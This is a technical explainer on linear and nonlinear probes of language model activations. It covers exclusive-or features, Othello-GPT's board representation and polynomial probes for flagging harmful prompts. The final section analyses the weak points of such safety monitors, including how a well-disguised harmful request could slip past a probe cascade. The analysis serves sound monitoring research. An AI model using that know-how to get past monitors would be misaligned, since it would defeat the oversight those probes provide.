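| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is the AND. The four columns are linearly independent, so other weights give any other truth table. For example, (B1 + B2 − 2C)/0.15 is the exclusive or, which nobody trained the layer to compute.

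### Competing explanations

Training on some other function of a and b could thus leave their exclusive or readable as a by-product. An earlier write-up of the same experiments, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, proposes this as an answer to Marks. It adds that the two features might not even need to be used together. If a layer computes ANDs for two separate groups of inputs, the write-up argues, spreading both computations over all its neurons averages out the errors and makes combinations across the groups readable too. This claim about separate groups is a conjecture, because the toy network was trained on all pairs. The write-up also acknowledges that there is no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model.

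A simpler version of the by-product account says that exclusive ors appear even without training, because a deep stack of nonlinear layers will contain almost any combination somewhere. Marks rejected this version because of the results from the shuffled network. But the theorem on random weights supports it, and so does the toy network, which gave a similar pattern with somewhat higher error when its first layer was frozen at random weights and only the readout was trained. These results can be reconciled, because the theorem assumes sparse features, no other content in the vector and an ideal readout, whereas Marks had to find the direction from 2,400 examples in a vector full of other information. In a test with artificial ±1 features and ten random layers, another researcher could read exclusive ors only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained language models may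 have that redundancy, and shuffling may remove it.

Interference between features is another possible source. Suppose the model writes feature a slightly differently when b is present, because the same attention heads carry both or because b has already pushed some neurons close to their limits. Then a's direction is p + b·r instead of p, and its contribution is

a(p + b·r) = a·p + ab·r

Any systematic effect of b on how the model represents a produces an ab term. On this view the term's presence is unsurprising, but the argument doesn't predict its size, which matters because Marks's probes could work only if the term stood out clearly from the noise.

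Shah also suggested that some exclusive ors are useful, because combining negation with other features is close to what a model must do to interpret "not". Marks accepted this for negation but saw no use for the exclusive or of "true" and "banana". One reply was that early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so a model might compute many and use only some of them. This would explain the useless combinations, but something would also have to stop the model from combining those combinations with each other.

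Marks tentatively favoured the explanation that the model computes useful features that happen to correlate with "a and b". For example, if a means that the first name is Michael and b means that the last name is Jordan, a feature for the basketball player represents "a and b" directly. For arbitrary pairs, many features might each correlate weakly with "a and b", and a probe could add them up. This explanation is consistent with the shuffled network's results, since that network computes no useful features. But near-perfect accuracy would require either very many such features or a few with very little noise, and Marks found both possibilities surprising for a pair such as speaker and negation.

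Whatever mechanism produces these directions, it can't produce one for every combination of many features. Twenty features have 190 pairwise exclusive ors, but more than a million if larger groups are included. A theorem by Forster on the sign patterns of matrices implies that a vector needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read every exclusive or of n independent features without error. For 25 features, 5,120 dimensions are too few. Shah expected combinations of three or more features to be much rarer than pairs, either because by-products fade as more features are combined or because larger combinations are less useful.

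### Probes that pick up an irrelevant property

Marks's main worry concerned linear probes trained on narrow data. Suppose p, q and r have length one and are at right angles to each other, and

z = c + αa·p + βb·q + γab·r

where α, β and γ measure how strongly the model represents each term. A developer trains a probe for a on data in which b is always −1. For example, a might mean that a statement is true, and b that it is about geography. In this data ab equals −a, so the two classes differ along αp − γr, and the probe learns that direction. Measured from its threshold, its score is a(α² + γ²) on the training data. Once b becomes +1, it is a(α² − γ²).

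If the exclusive or is as strong as a, the new score is zero for every input and the probe does no better than chance. Marks pointed out that linear probes usually generalize better than this to new data. Shah replied that models represent basic features more strongly than combinations of them. If the exclusive or is half as strong as a (γ = α/2), the score keeps its sign and shrinks to 60 percent of its original size. With α = 1 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.4 in every direction, accuracy would fall only from 99.7 to about 95 percent.

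Marks's data support Shah on this point. Negation varied along the direction of greatest variance in the activations and the speaker along the third, while their exclusive or became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements worked much less well on negated ones. In the negation case, the competing feature is whether the city is in the country named. It matches truth on every plain statement and is the opposite of truth on every negated one, and there is good reason to expect the model to represent it strongly. Shah regarded this as the familiar problem of a spurious correlation in the training data. Marks accepted that description but thought the problem harder to fix, because nobody can vary every combination of irrelevant properties in a dataset. He still expected the combinations to be too faint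 to matter in most cases.

The toy network gives another reason to expect probes to generalise. In the table above, reading the first input alone takes weights with a total size of about 13.3, and reading the exclusive or takes 26.7. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* predicts that the usual penalty on large weights will therefore favour the basic feature, though it notes that the order can reverse for some settings. However, this argument compares probes that each read only one of the two features, and a probe trained on narrow data will normally learn a mixture of both.

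The interaction terms in a quadratic probe can create the problem that Marks feared in linear probes, even if the model stores no exclusive ors. With b fixed at −1, the product of the scores along p and q is −a, which predicts the label as well as the score along p does. If the product and the score along p have a similar scale, training with a penalty on large weights will split the weight between them, and the two terms will cancel when b changes to 1.

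### Architectural explanations of linear readability

Marks's measurements are from a 2023 model, and the later work on his question consists of theorems and toy networks. Research in 2026 has examined the broader question of why linear probes work so well on networks with many nonlinear steps. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains their success with tensor products. In this account, a network represents "dog as subject" by multiplying a vector for the word (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role), then adds these products across the sentence. The paper constructs linear probes for subject, verb and object from this description and compares them with trained probes. If the description is right, a linear probe for the subject already detects an interaction, because the network has multiplied the word and role vectors.

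Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from the transformer's architecture. A transformer reads its residual stream through linear maps when attention copies information between tokens and when the last layer scores the next token. They prove that if such a map decodes a feature, the relevant information must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. The map's output for the feature is a weighted sum w·z, so contexts with the same output can differ only at right angles to w. But the proof assumes that a linear map can decode the feature, which is most of what needs explaining. It gives no reason to expect a direction for the exclusive or of speaker and negation, which no later part of the model is known to read.

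Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent and guessing would reach about 1 percent. With other random seeds, some models arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded on those models. So a model with a nonlinear output layer can hold an answer in a form that a linear probe mostly misses. The MLP blocks inside an ordinary language model also read the residual stream nonlinearly. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features used through nonlinear gating, such as the computation of attention weights.

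## The colour of pieces in Othello-GPT

In 2022 an MLP probe beat a linear probe by almost 19 percentage points on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A year later other researchers changed the labels, and a linear probe matched the MLP probe. A nonlinear probe's advantage can therefore come from the researcher's choice of variable.

### A model trained only on moves

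In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc flips to the player's colour. A move can flip discs far from the new disc, and the same disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of the squares played so far, with no colours, rules or board, and its only task is to predict the next square. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the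 four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the 512 activations at the latest move. The linear probes had an error rate of 20.4 percent at the best layer, compared with 1.7 percent for the MLP probes.

Li and colleagues also probed a network with random weights, where the best error rates were 26.7 percent for linear probes and 25.4 percent for MLP probes. The MLP probes therefore weren't computing the board state from traces of the moves. But this control can't rule out a smaller computation by the probe, such as combining two features that only the trained model has computed.

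The model also uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output matched a board with a disc changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors after the same adjustment. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

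### Mine or theirs

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted this conclusion and looked at individual neurons in the model. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes one that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the neuron was detecting that D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

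Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were highly accurate, and their weights were almost exact negatives of each other. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on all turns together, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". They compared the accuracy of three kinds of probe at their best layers:

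| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The reason is a product. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

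c = m·t

This is the exclusive or again, since a disc is black exactly when m and t agree. A linear probe therefore can't read colour from activations that contain m·p + t·q, where p and q are directions, but have no m·t term.

A quadratic probe can multiply the scores along p and q. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units per square, because

ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) = |m + t|

which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. On an empty square m is 0, and the result is 1. Nanda suggested that the original MLP probe had learned something like this, though he offered it as speculation. The model has easy access to t, since it receives the position of each move in the list, and apart from rare passes the turn depends only on whether that position is odd or even.

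The linear probes' error rates fit this account. After n moves there are n + 4 discs on the board, so on average over a game's first 59 moves, 34 of the 64 squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours at random would get an average of 17 squares wrong, or 26.6 percent. The best linear probe on the random network had almost exactly this error rate. Linear probes on the trained model did a little better, so they got more than half the colours right. Part of this advantage may come simply from whose turn it is, because the player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped others, and so tends to have more discs on the board.

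If Othello-GPT stored m·t strongly along a direction of its own, as LLaMA-2-13B does with some exclusive ors, the first linear probes would have worked.

### What relabelling changed

The MLP probe had found real information. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert colour into ownership and back, so the two sets of labels describe the same board. Relabelling only moved the multiplication from the probe to the data preparation. Since t² = 1, c = m·t implies m = c·t, which the researcher can compute before training the probe.

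It also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream at each layer, pointing in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square. For flipped discs, the model made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. For erased discs, the averages were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73.

The earlier interventions, whose success had seemed to support a nonlinear representation, would also work on a linear one. On any given turn t is fixed, so m·t changes in proportion to m. Gradient descent can therefore change a disc's colour by moving the activations along that square's ownership direction. Changing t would also flip the colour, but it would flip every other disc too, and the target position differs from the original by only one disc.

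The same comparison can reveal an interaction in other data. If a researcher suspects that a second property matters, they can split the examples by that property and train a linear probe on each half, giving weights w₊ and w₋. Then (w₊ + w₋)/2 is the part that works regardless of the second property, and (w₊ − w₋)/2 is the part whose sign depends on it. In Othello-GPT, the first part is nearly zero. On 512 neurons, the two linear probes have 1,026 coefficients, including biases, while a full quadratic probe has 131,328 for squares and products alone.

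It is hard to think of the right property. Li and colleagues knew whose turn it was in every position and still labelled the discs by colour, as a person looking at the board would. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The second property must also be available when the probe is in use. In Othello one can get it by counting moves, but a monitor applied to an unknown user's prompt may not have an equivalent shortcut. The probe would then have to find the second property in the activations and do the multiplication itself.

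Nanda and colleagues also give an example in which either label would be reasonable. Suppose a model that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. Newton's law uses squared distance. Whether the representation is linear depends on which quantity one takes to be the feature.

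*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that smaller Othello models also represent the board linearly, even one with a single layer. Interventions on the one-layer model showed that it did not use the representation to choose moves, whereas interventions on a four-layer model worked about as well as on the original. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

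### Products of squares and colours

With three labels for each of 64 squares, a linear probe learns 192 separate directions. It learns the directions for "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" independently, although the colour is the same and the squares are adjacent. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) revisits Othello-GPT to test whether the directions have common parts.

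The probe uses tensor products, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, with squares as the roles and colours as the fillers. Each square s has a vector r_s, and each colour c ("mine", "theirs" or "empty") has a vector f_c. For a square s with colour c, the table r_s f_cᵀ contains the product of each number in r_s with each number in f_c. Adding the tables for all 64 squares gives the binding matrix B, which represents the whole board. If the square vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying B by r_s cancels the terms for the other squares and gives the vector of the colour on square s.

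The tensor product probe works in the opposite direction. It computes B from the activation vector with a learned linear map and then gives each combination of square and colour the score

r_sᵀ B f_c

Training adjusts the map, the square vectors and the colour vectors together. The probe never multiplies two neurons, even though its formula contains products. Every entry of B is a weighted sum of neurons, and r_s and f_c are constants once training ends, so the score is also a weighted sum of neurons. The probe therefore can't detect anything that a linear probe can't. Its purpose is to describe how the linear directions relate to one another.

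With 52 numbers per square and two per colour, the probe reached 99 percent accuracy, about the same as the linear probes. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with their 98,304. Most of the reduction comes from using two numbers per colour, which gives each square two directions instead of three. Two are enough because adding the same amount to all three scores for a square leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues point out that a version with 64 numbers per square is just a rewritten form of the linear probes, and by their formula it has 69,638 parameters. Only the remaining reduction of 13,056 depends on squares sharing dimensions.

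Lee and colleagues then tested whether any compression of the linear probes would work as well as the tensor product probe. They used singular value decomposition, which approximates a table of weights using its most important directions. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed linear probes reached only 85 percent accuracy, and they needed about 50 percent more parameters to reach 99 percent. This suggests that the division into squares and colours fits the data. However, the comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained under its constraint, while the linear probes were trained without one and compressed afterwards.

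In one control experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones. They gave each combination of square and colour its own random vector, then added up the 64 vectors for the board. These vectors have no common parts by construction, yet a tensor product probe reached 99 percent accuracy on the artificial activations. So the probe's accuracy alone is not evidence that a model builds its representation from squares and colours.

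On Othello-GPT, about 60 percent of each learned square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch its square on the board, a much higher share than in the controls. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 percent for the random vectors and 3 percent for a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured squares. Some of the board geometry in the vectors thus comes from the statistics of the game and the design of the probe, but Othello-GPT's activations add more.

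Lee and colleagues intervened by replacing one square's colour vector inside the binding matrix and converting the change back into activations. The model's errors fell almost to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. Adding the ordinary linear directions worked equally well, so this test gives no reason to prefer the tensor product description. The test also allowed them to try many intervention strengths on each position. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or uses separate spaces for squares and colours.

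### A feature hidden in the size of a score

A better label removed the need for a nonlinear probe in Othello-GPT, but it doesn't in a small network released in 2026. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, asked contestants in its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* to examine this network, which predicts eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a question. BlueDot told them that at one layer the network represents seven of the properties linearly and the remaining one differently.

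One contestant trained a linear and an MLP probe for each property on the layer's 64 neurons. For seven properties, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987. The MLP probe detected the feature, but its weights did not provide a simple explanation of how the network stored it.

The contestant then tested explanations, starting with the simplest. None of the 63 combinations of two other labels, using AND, OR and exclusive or, agreed with the country label on more than 51.2 percent of texts. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation vector gave 49.5 percent accuracy. The length of the activation vector predicted the label better, with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tended to have shorter vectors. The label evidently depended on distance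 from the centre, but more along some directions than others.

A quadratic probe can weight distances along each direction differently. To keep the probe small, the contestant first reduced the activations to the eight directions along which they varied most. This gave the probe 44 terms, counting linear terms, squares and products, compared with 2,144 for all 64 neurons. It reached an AUROC of 0.973. Rotating its axes to remove the products left eight squares, one with a weight of −8.47 and the next largest with −2.58. The square along the first axis reached 0.944 by itself.

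That axis was close to the direction of the linear probe for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The square of the food probe's score predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976, slightly better than the whole quadratic probe. The sign of the score indicates whether the text mentions food, and its size indicates whether the text mentions a country, with scores near zero meaning that it does. The two labels were unrelated in the data, and each of their four combinations made up about a quarter of the 1,500 texts.

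Another contestant described country as an exclusive or with food, and a little algebra shows that the two descriptions are compatible. Let f be +1 for texts that mention food and −1 for the others, and let g be the same for countries. Suppose the position along the axis is

x = 2f − fg

The four combinations then fall at these points:

| Food | Country | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
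| Yes | No | 3 | 9 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| No | No | −3 | 9 |

The axis x contains food, f, and the exclusive-or term, fg. Squaring x multiplies these terms together, and because f·fg = g, the result is x² = 5 − 4g, which depends only on country. Othello-GPT's colours follow the same pattern, with whose turn it is in place of food, ownership in place of the exclusive or, and colour in place of country.

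The two networks differ in what they have to output. Othello-GPT never has to output whether a disc is black, so ownership is the more natural variable for it. BlueDot's network has to predict country, so its later layers must undo the encoding. A researcher could relabel the texts by the exclusive or of food and country, but the network would still need a nonlinear step to recover country. The puzzle is therefore a real example of a useful feature that a linear probe misses. It doesn't show how common such features are, because BlueDot presents its network as an exception.

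The first contestant also hid country in a network another way, by training a linear classifier to predict country from two dimensions of the activations while training the rest of the network to make the classifier fail. At the end, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.519 and an MLP probe 0.974, and the network still predicted country with 94.9 percent accuracy. The texts that mention a country had split into two clusters, with the other texts in between. The training had changed the form of the information without removing it, and a single squared term along the line between the clusters would be enough to recover it.

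## Polynomial probes for harmful prompts

BlueDot built its puzzle so that a linear probe would miss one property. Developers don't design chatbots that way, and harm is a much looser category than mentions of a country, so only an experiment can show whether interaction terms help detect harmful prompts. Oldfield and colleagues tested this on four open-weight language models, using a probe they call a truncated polynomial classifier. On new prompts, its F1 score (out of 100) was 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than a linear probe's across the four models.

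### Five probes in one polynomial

The classifier takes the average activation vector of a prompt, z, and computes

s = w₀ + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe, and the terms with k = 2 turn it into a low-rank quadratic probe. For each higher degree the classifier learns another 64 directions, takes the weighted sum of the neurons along each one, and raises it to the third, fourth or fifth power. Truncating the polynomial means leaving out every term above some degree, so one trained polynomial contains five probes of increasing size.

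A more general cubic term would multiply three different weighted sums, (u·z)(v·z)(t·z), and would need three sets of directions. It would also learn six separate coefficients for any three neurons, although z₁z₂z₃ is the same product in any order. Cubing a single sum makes all six equal, which is why Oldfield and colleagues call their version symmetric. On Gemma 3 27B, the symmetric version performed about as well as the general one at every rank they tried. At rank 64 and degree 5, the symmetric version has 1.38 million coefficients, while the general one would have 4.82 million.

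Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial probe one degree at a time. They first fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze its weights. They then add the quadratic term and adjust only its directions and λs, so that the total score predicts the labels as well as possible. They freeze those too and move on to the cubic term. Each new term therefore learns to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

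Training all the terms together gives no such guarantee for the shorter versions. The linear part might give a harmful prompt a score of −3 and the quadratic part might add 5. The total of 2 would correctly flag the prompt, but a monitor that stopped after the linear part would let it through. When Oldfield and colleagues trained polynomials this way, the shorter versions were unreliable, whereas polynomials trained term by term worked well at every degree.

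Freezing the weights also makes the results easier to interpret. The linear part is identical at every degree, so any difference between the degree-one and degree-two versions comes from squares and products. However, that difference need not come from an interaction between features. Squares are never negative, so a quadratic term usually has a nonzero average and shifts the scores of all prompts, much as changing the bias would.

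### One prompt through the cascade

A developer can use the same degree for every prompt, or compute higher-degree terms only when the lower-degree ones give an uncertain result. Oldfield and colleagues call the second option a cascade. It computes the linear score, converts it to a probability of harm, and stops if that probability is at most a chosen threshold τ or at least 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the quadratic term and checks again, and so on up to degree 5.

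Their illustration, which they describe as contrived, uses the prompt "How do I make a bomb?"

| Terms included | Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| Linear and quadratic | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Linear, quadratic and higher | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Suppose τ is 0.2 and the last row adds only the cubic term. The cascade continues while the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, so it runs through the linear and quadratic terms, then stops after the cubic term at 0.801 and flags the prompt as harmful. With τ at 0.4, it would stop after the quadratic term, where the probability is 0.65. With τ at 0.5, it always stops after the linear term, and here it would classify the prompt as harmless.

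This procedure can correct only linear scores close to zero. If someone disguises a harmful request so well that its linear score is −3, the predicted probability of harm is 0.05, and a cascade with τ at 0.1 stops before computing any interaction terms. The cascade is better suited to an exclusive-or label. A linear probe that can't fit the label gives most prompts a probability near one half, so the cascade goes on to compute the interaction terms, which can fit it.

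The stopping rule also relies on accurate probabilities. Oldfield and colleagues measured the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful prompts. The gap was 0.007 for the linear probe and 0.018 at degree 5, so both are well calibrated on average, but the extra terms made calibration slightly worse.

Oldfield and colleagues report that a cascade with a medium to high τ often matches the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. The increase is slight only relative to the full polynomial. Each higher degree has 64 times as many coefficients as the linear probe, so sending one prompt in 64 on to the quadratic term doubles the average number of parameters used. The reduction from using a cascade hardly matters in absolute terms, because the full polynomial is about 0.005 percent of the size of Gemma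 and runs once per prompt, while Gemma processes every token.

### Results on WildGuardMix

The main dataset is WildGuardMix, a public collection released in 2024 that includes many prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It has about 86,800 training examples and 1,725 test examples. Oldfield and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the training examples as a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate. They probed Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, and two models without chat training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, they trained probes at two layers with five random seeds and reported each probe's results at the layer where it had the best validation score.

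They compared the polynomial with two kinds of MLP probe of the same size. One has a single hidden layer. The other, the early-exit MLP, has several layers with an output after each, so it can also stop early. The bilinear probe has only a quadratic part. These are the F1 scores on the test set:

| Probe | Gemma | Qwen | gpt-oss | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
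| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Early-exit MLP | 88.39 | 85.24 | 87.31 | 83.84 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.83 points on Gemma, 0.04 on Qwen, 1.35 on gpt-oss and 1.24 on Llama. If half the test prompts are harmful and a probe catches about 750 of them, the polynomial probe would make about 16 fewer mistakes than the linear probe on Gemma, one fewer on Qwen, and 26 or 27 fewer on each of gpt-oss and Llama.

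Differences of this size are close to what chance could produce. Averaging over five seeds reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in the choice of prompts, because all five runs are tested on the same 1,725. If two equally good probes disagreed on 60 of those prompts, the difference in their error counts would have a standard deviation of about 8. The 60 is a guess, because the published averages don't include confidence intervals or a count of disagreements. Under that assumption, the results for gpt-oss and Llama are fairly convincing, the result for Gemma is borderline, and the result for Qwen is no gain.

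The MLP probes reach similar scores, which suggests that the products themselves are not essential. On gpt-oss, the plain MLP achieves 1.16 of the 1.35 points. The polynomial probe beats the plain MLP on all four models, but by only 0.09 to 0.71 points, and the MLP is slightly ahead on the gpt-oss validation set.

A nonlinear probe can also do better on this task without any two features interacting. WildGuardMix divides harm into 14 categories, and a prompt needs to fall into only one of them to count as harmful. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each of three categories. A clear request for help with fraud might score (3, 0, 0) along them, and a harmless question that touches on all three topics might score (1, 1, 1). A linear probe with equal weights gives both prompts a total of 3, while adding the squares gives 9 for the first and 3 for the second. The features are all linearly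 represented, and the probe only has to treat one strong sign of harm differently from several weak ones. So the gains in the table are not evidence that the models represent harm in a form that linear probes can't read.

Oldfield and colleagues also asked separate language models to classify the test prompts. GPT-4o mini did best, with an F1 score of 86.63, and Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built for moderation, scored 76.85. A linear probe at layer 40 of Gemma scored 86.86, higher than any of these language models, and a polynomial probe at the same layer scored 88.50. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the probes had an advantage because they were trained on prompts labelled by the same standard as the test set.

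### The bilinear baseline

The bilinear probe may not isolate the contribution of pairwise terms, and its results vary across models. On Gemma, it gains 0.76 points over the linear probe, compared with the polynomial's 0.83, using a quarter of the polynomial's coefficients. On Llama, it beats the polynomial by 0.30 points, so the cubic and higher terms did not help there. On Qwen, it scores 0.66 points below the linear probe.

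How to read the Qwen result depends on whether the bilinear probe also has a linear part. Its published formula, zᵀAᵀAz, has none, and amounts to adding up the squares of 64 weighted sums. That takes 64 × 5,376 = 344,064 coefficients on Gemma. Oldfield and colleagues list 344,129, which is 65 more. A separate set of linear weights would need another 5,376, so there isn't one. The 65 could be an overall bias and one further number per direction. If that number multiplies the square, the probe still has no linear part. If it is an offset b inside the square, then

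(a·z + b)² = (a·z)² + 2b(a·z) + b²

and the middle term is linear.

The probe's high scores make offsets the more likely reading. A sum of pure squares gives z and −z the same score. Oldfield and colleagues rescale the neurons before training, and if this centres them on zero, as standard rescaling does, the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one lie on opposite sides of zero. A linear probe relies on that difference, but pure squares would make poor use of it, so it is hard to see how a probe limited to them could beat the linear one on three of the four models.

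The cleaner comparison is between the polynomial cut off at degree one and the same polynomial cut off at degree two. The baseline differs from a linear probe by more than the added products, because it has to learn any linear part it has together with its squares.

### Gains that shrink outside the training data

Every probe in the table scored about ten points higher on the validation set than on the test set. The polynomial's advantage over the linear probe also differed between the two:

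| Model | Gain on validation set | Gain on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama | 2.08 | 1.24 |

From the validation set to the test set, the polynomial probe's gain in points shrank on two models and grew on the other two. But a linear probe that scores 97.83 has little room for improvement, so a fairer measure is the share of the distance to 100 that the polynomial closes. That share falls on all four models, from between 24 and 44 percent on the validation set to between 0.3 and 10 percent on the test set.

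The validation prompts are a random sample of the training data, so they share its sources, phrasings and labelling habits. A flexible probe can learn these patterns, but they help much less on a separately built test set. Choosing settings on the validation set probably also inflates validation scores a little, but with 17,352 examples this effect should be far too small to explain a ten-point gap.

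The polynomial has plenty of freedom to learn such habits, with about 20 coefficients per training prompt on Gemma. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test it on small training sets, where they expect both polynomial and MLP probes to need stronger regularisation to prevent overfitting.

Results on a second dataset support this explanation. BeaverTails has about 301,000 training and 30,000 test examples, and probe scores on its validation and test sets differ by at most 0.6 points. Here the gains do carry over to the test set, where the degree-5 polynomial improves on the linear probe's F1 by 0.80 points on Gemma, 2.79 on Qwen, 2.05 on gpt-oss and 2.21 on Llama. The bilinear probe achieves nearly all of this gain on each model, with an improvement of at least 0.69 points, so terms beyond degree two add almost nothing.

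However, BeaverTails is weaker evidence about harmful prompts because its labels describe whether a question and its answer together are safe. Oldfield and colleagues treat these labels as only a noisy substitute for labels on the prompt. The noise may explain why all the nonlinear probes score about 83. The first version of their paper gave BeaverTails and WildGuardMix equal prominence, but the ICLR 2026 version reports the BeaverTails results only in the appendix.

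### Choosing a better layer

The choice of layer can matter as much as the interaction terms. On Gemma, moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raises its test F1 by 1.17 points, from 86.86 to 88.03, which is more than the polynomial adds at layer 32.

Oldfield and colleagues also compared the two probes at six layers in each of three Llama models. In all three, both probes had their best validation score at the same layer, and these are the test results there:

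| Model | Layer | Linear | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 82.91 | 83.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 84.62 | 84.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 84.84 | 85.23 |

The gains are now 0.51, 0.16 and 0.39 points. The model in the second row showed a gain of 1.24 points in the main comparison, which considered only layers 16 and 20. A linear probe at layer 12 scores slightly higher than the degree-5 polynomial did at layer 16. A developer who has tried only one or two layers should therefore try more before adding interaction terms.

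The polynomial probe still has some advantage, scoring higher than the linear probe in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and layer. All 18 use the same prompts, so they aren't independent tests, but the pattern would be surprising if the extra terms did nothing. These terms seem to help most where the linear probe is weak. In the 1B model, the gain is 1.8 points at layers 10 and 12, after the linear probe's peak at layer 8. The information may still be present in those later layers in a less linear form, or a more flexible probe may perform better on noisier layers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

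### Two categories with larger gains

On their project page, Oldfield and colleagues highlight an accuracy gain of up to 10 percent on particular categories of harmful prompts. The figure comes from layer 40 of Gemma, where accuracy rose as follows:

| Category | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 69.1 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
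| Social stereotypes | 67.1 | 68.4 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 76.3 |

Oldfield and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in each category, but one can estimate it from the percentages. Every percentage in the first row corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 81, and every one in the second to a whole number out of 76. If those are the sizes, the polynomial's headline gains are eight prompts about private information (64 classified correctly instead of 56) and seven about stereotypes (58 instead of 51).

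Whether a gain of eight prompts out of 81 is reliable depends on how many prompts the polynomial probe got wrong that the linear probe got right. If it corrected eight errors and introduced none, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 12 and introduced four, a coin toss for each of the 16 changes would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. These two categories also had the largest gains among the 14, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the real effect.

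The other categories show a similar trend. Accuracy rose in six of the 14 and fell in none, although the linear probe was already perfect in four of the unchanged ones. For fraud, it rose from 78.3 to 85.0 percent. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed almost the same, at 93.4 percent for the linear probe and 93.5 for the full polynomial. The polynomial caught more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms, so it separated the two classes better, at least at this layer, rather than just flagging more prompts overall.

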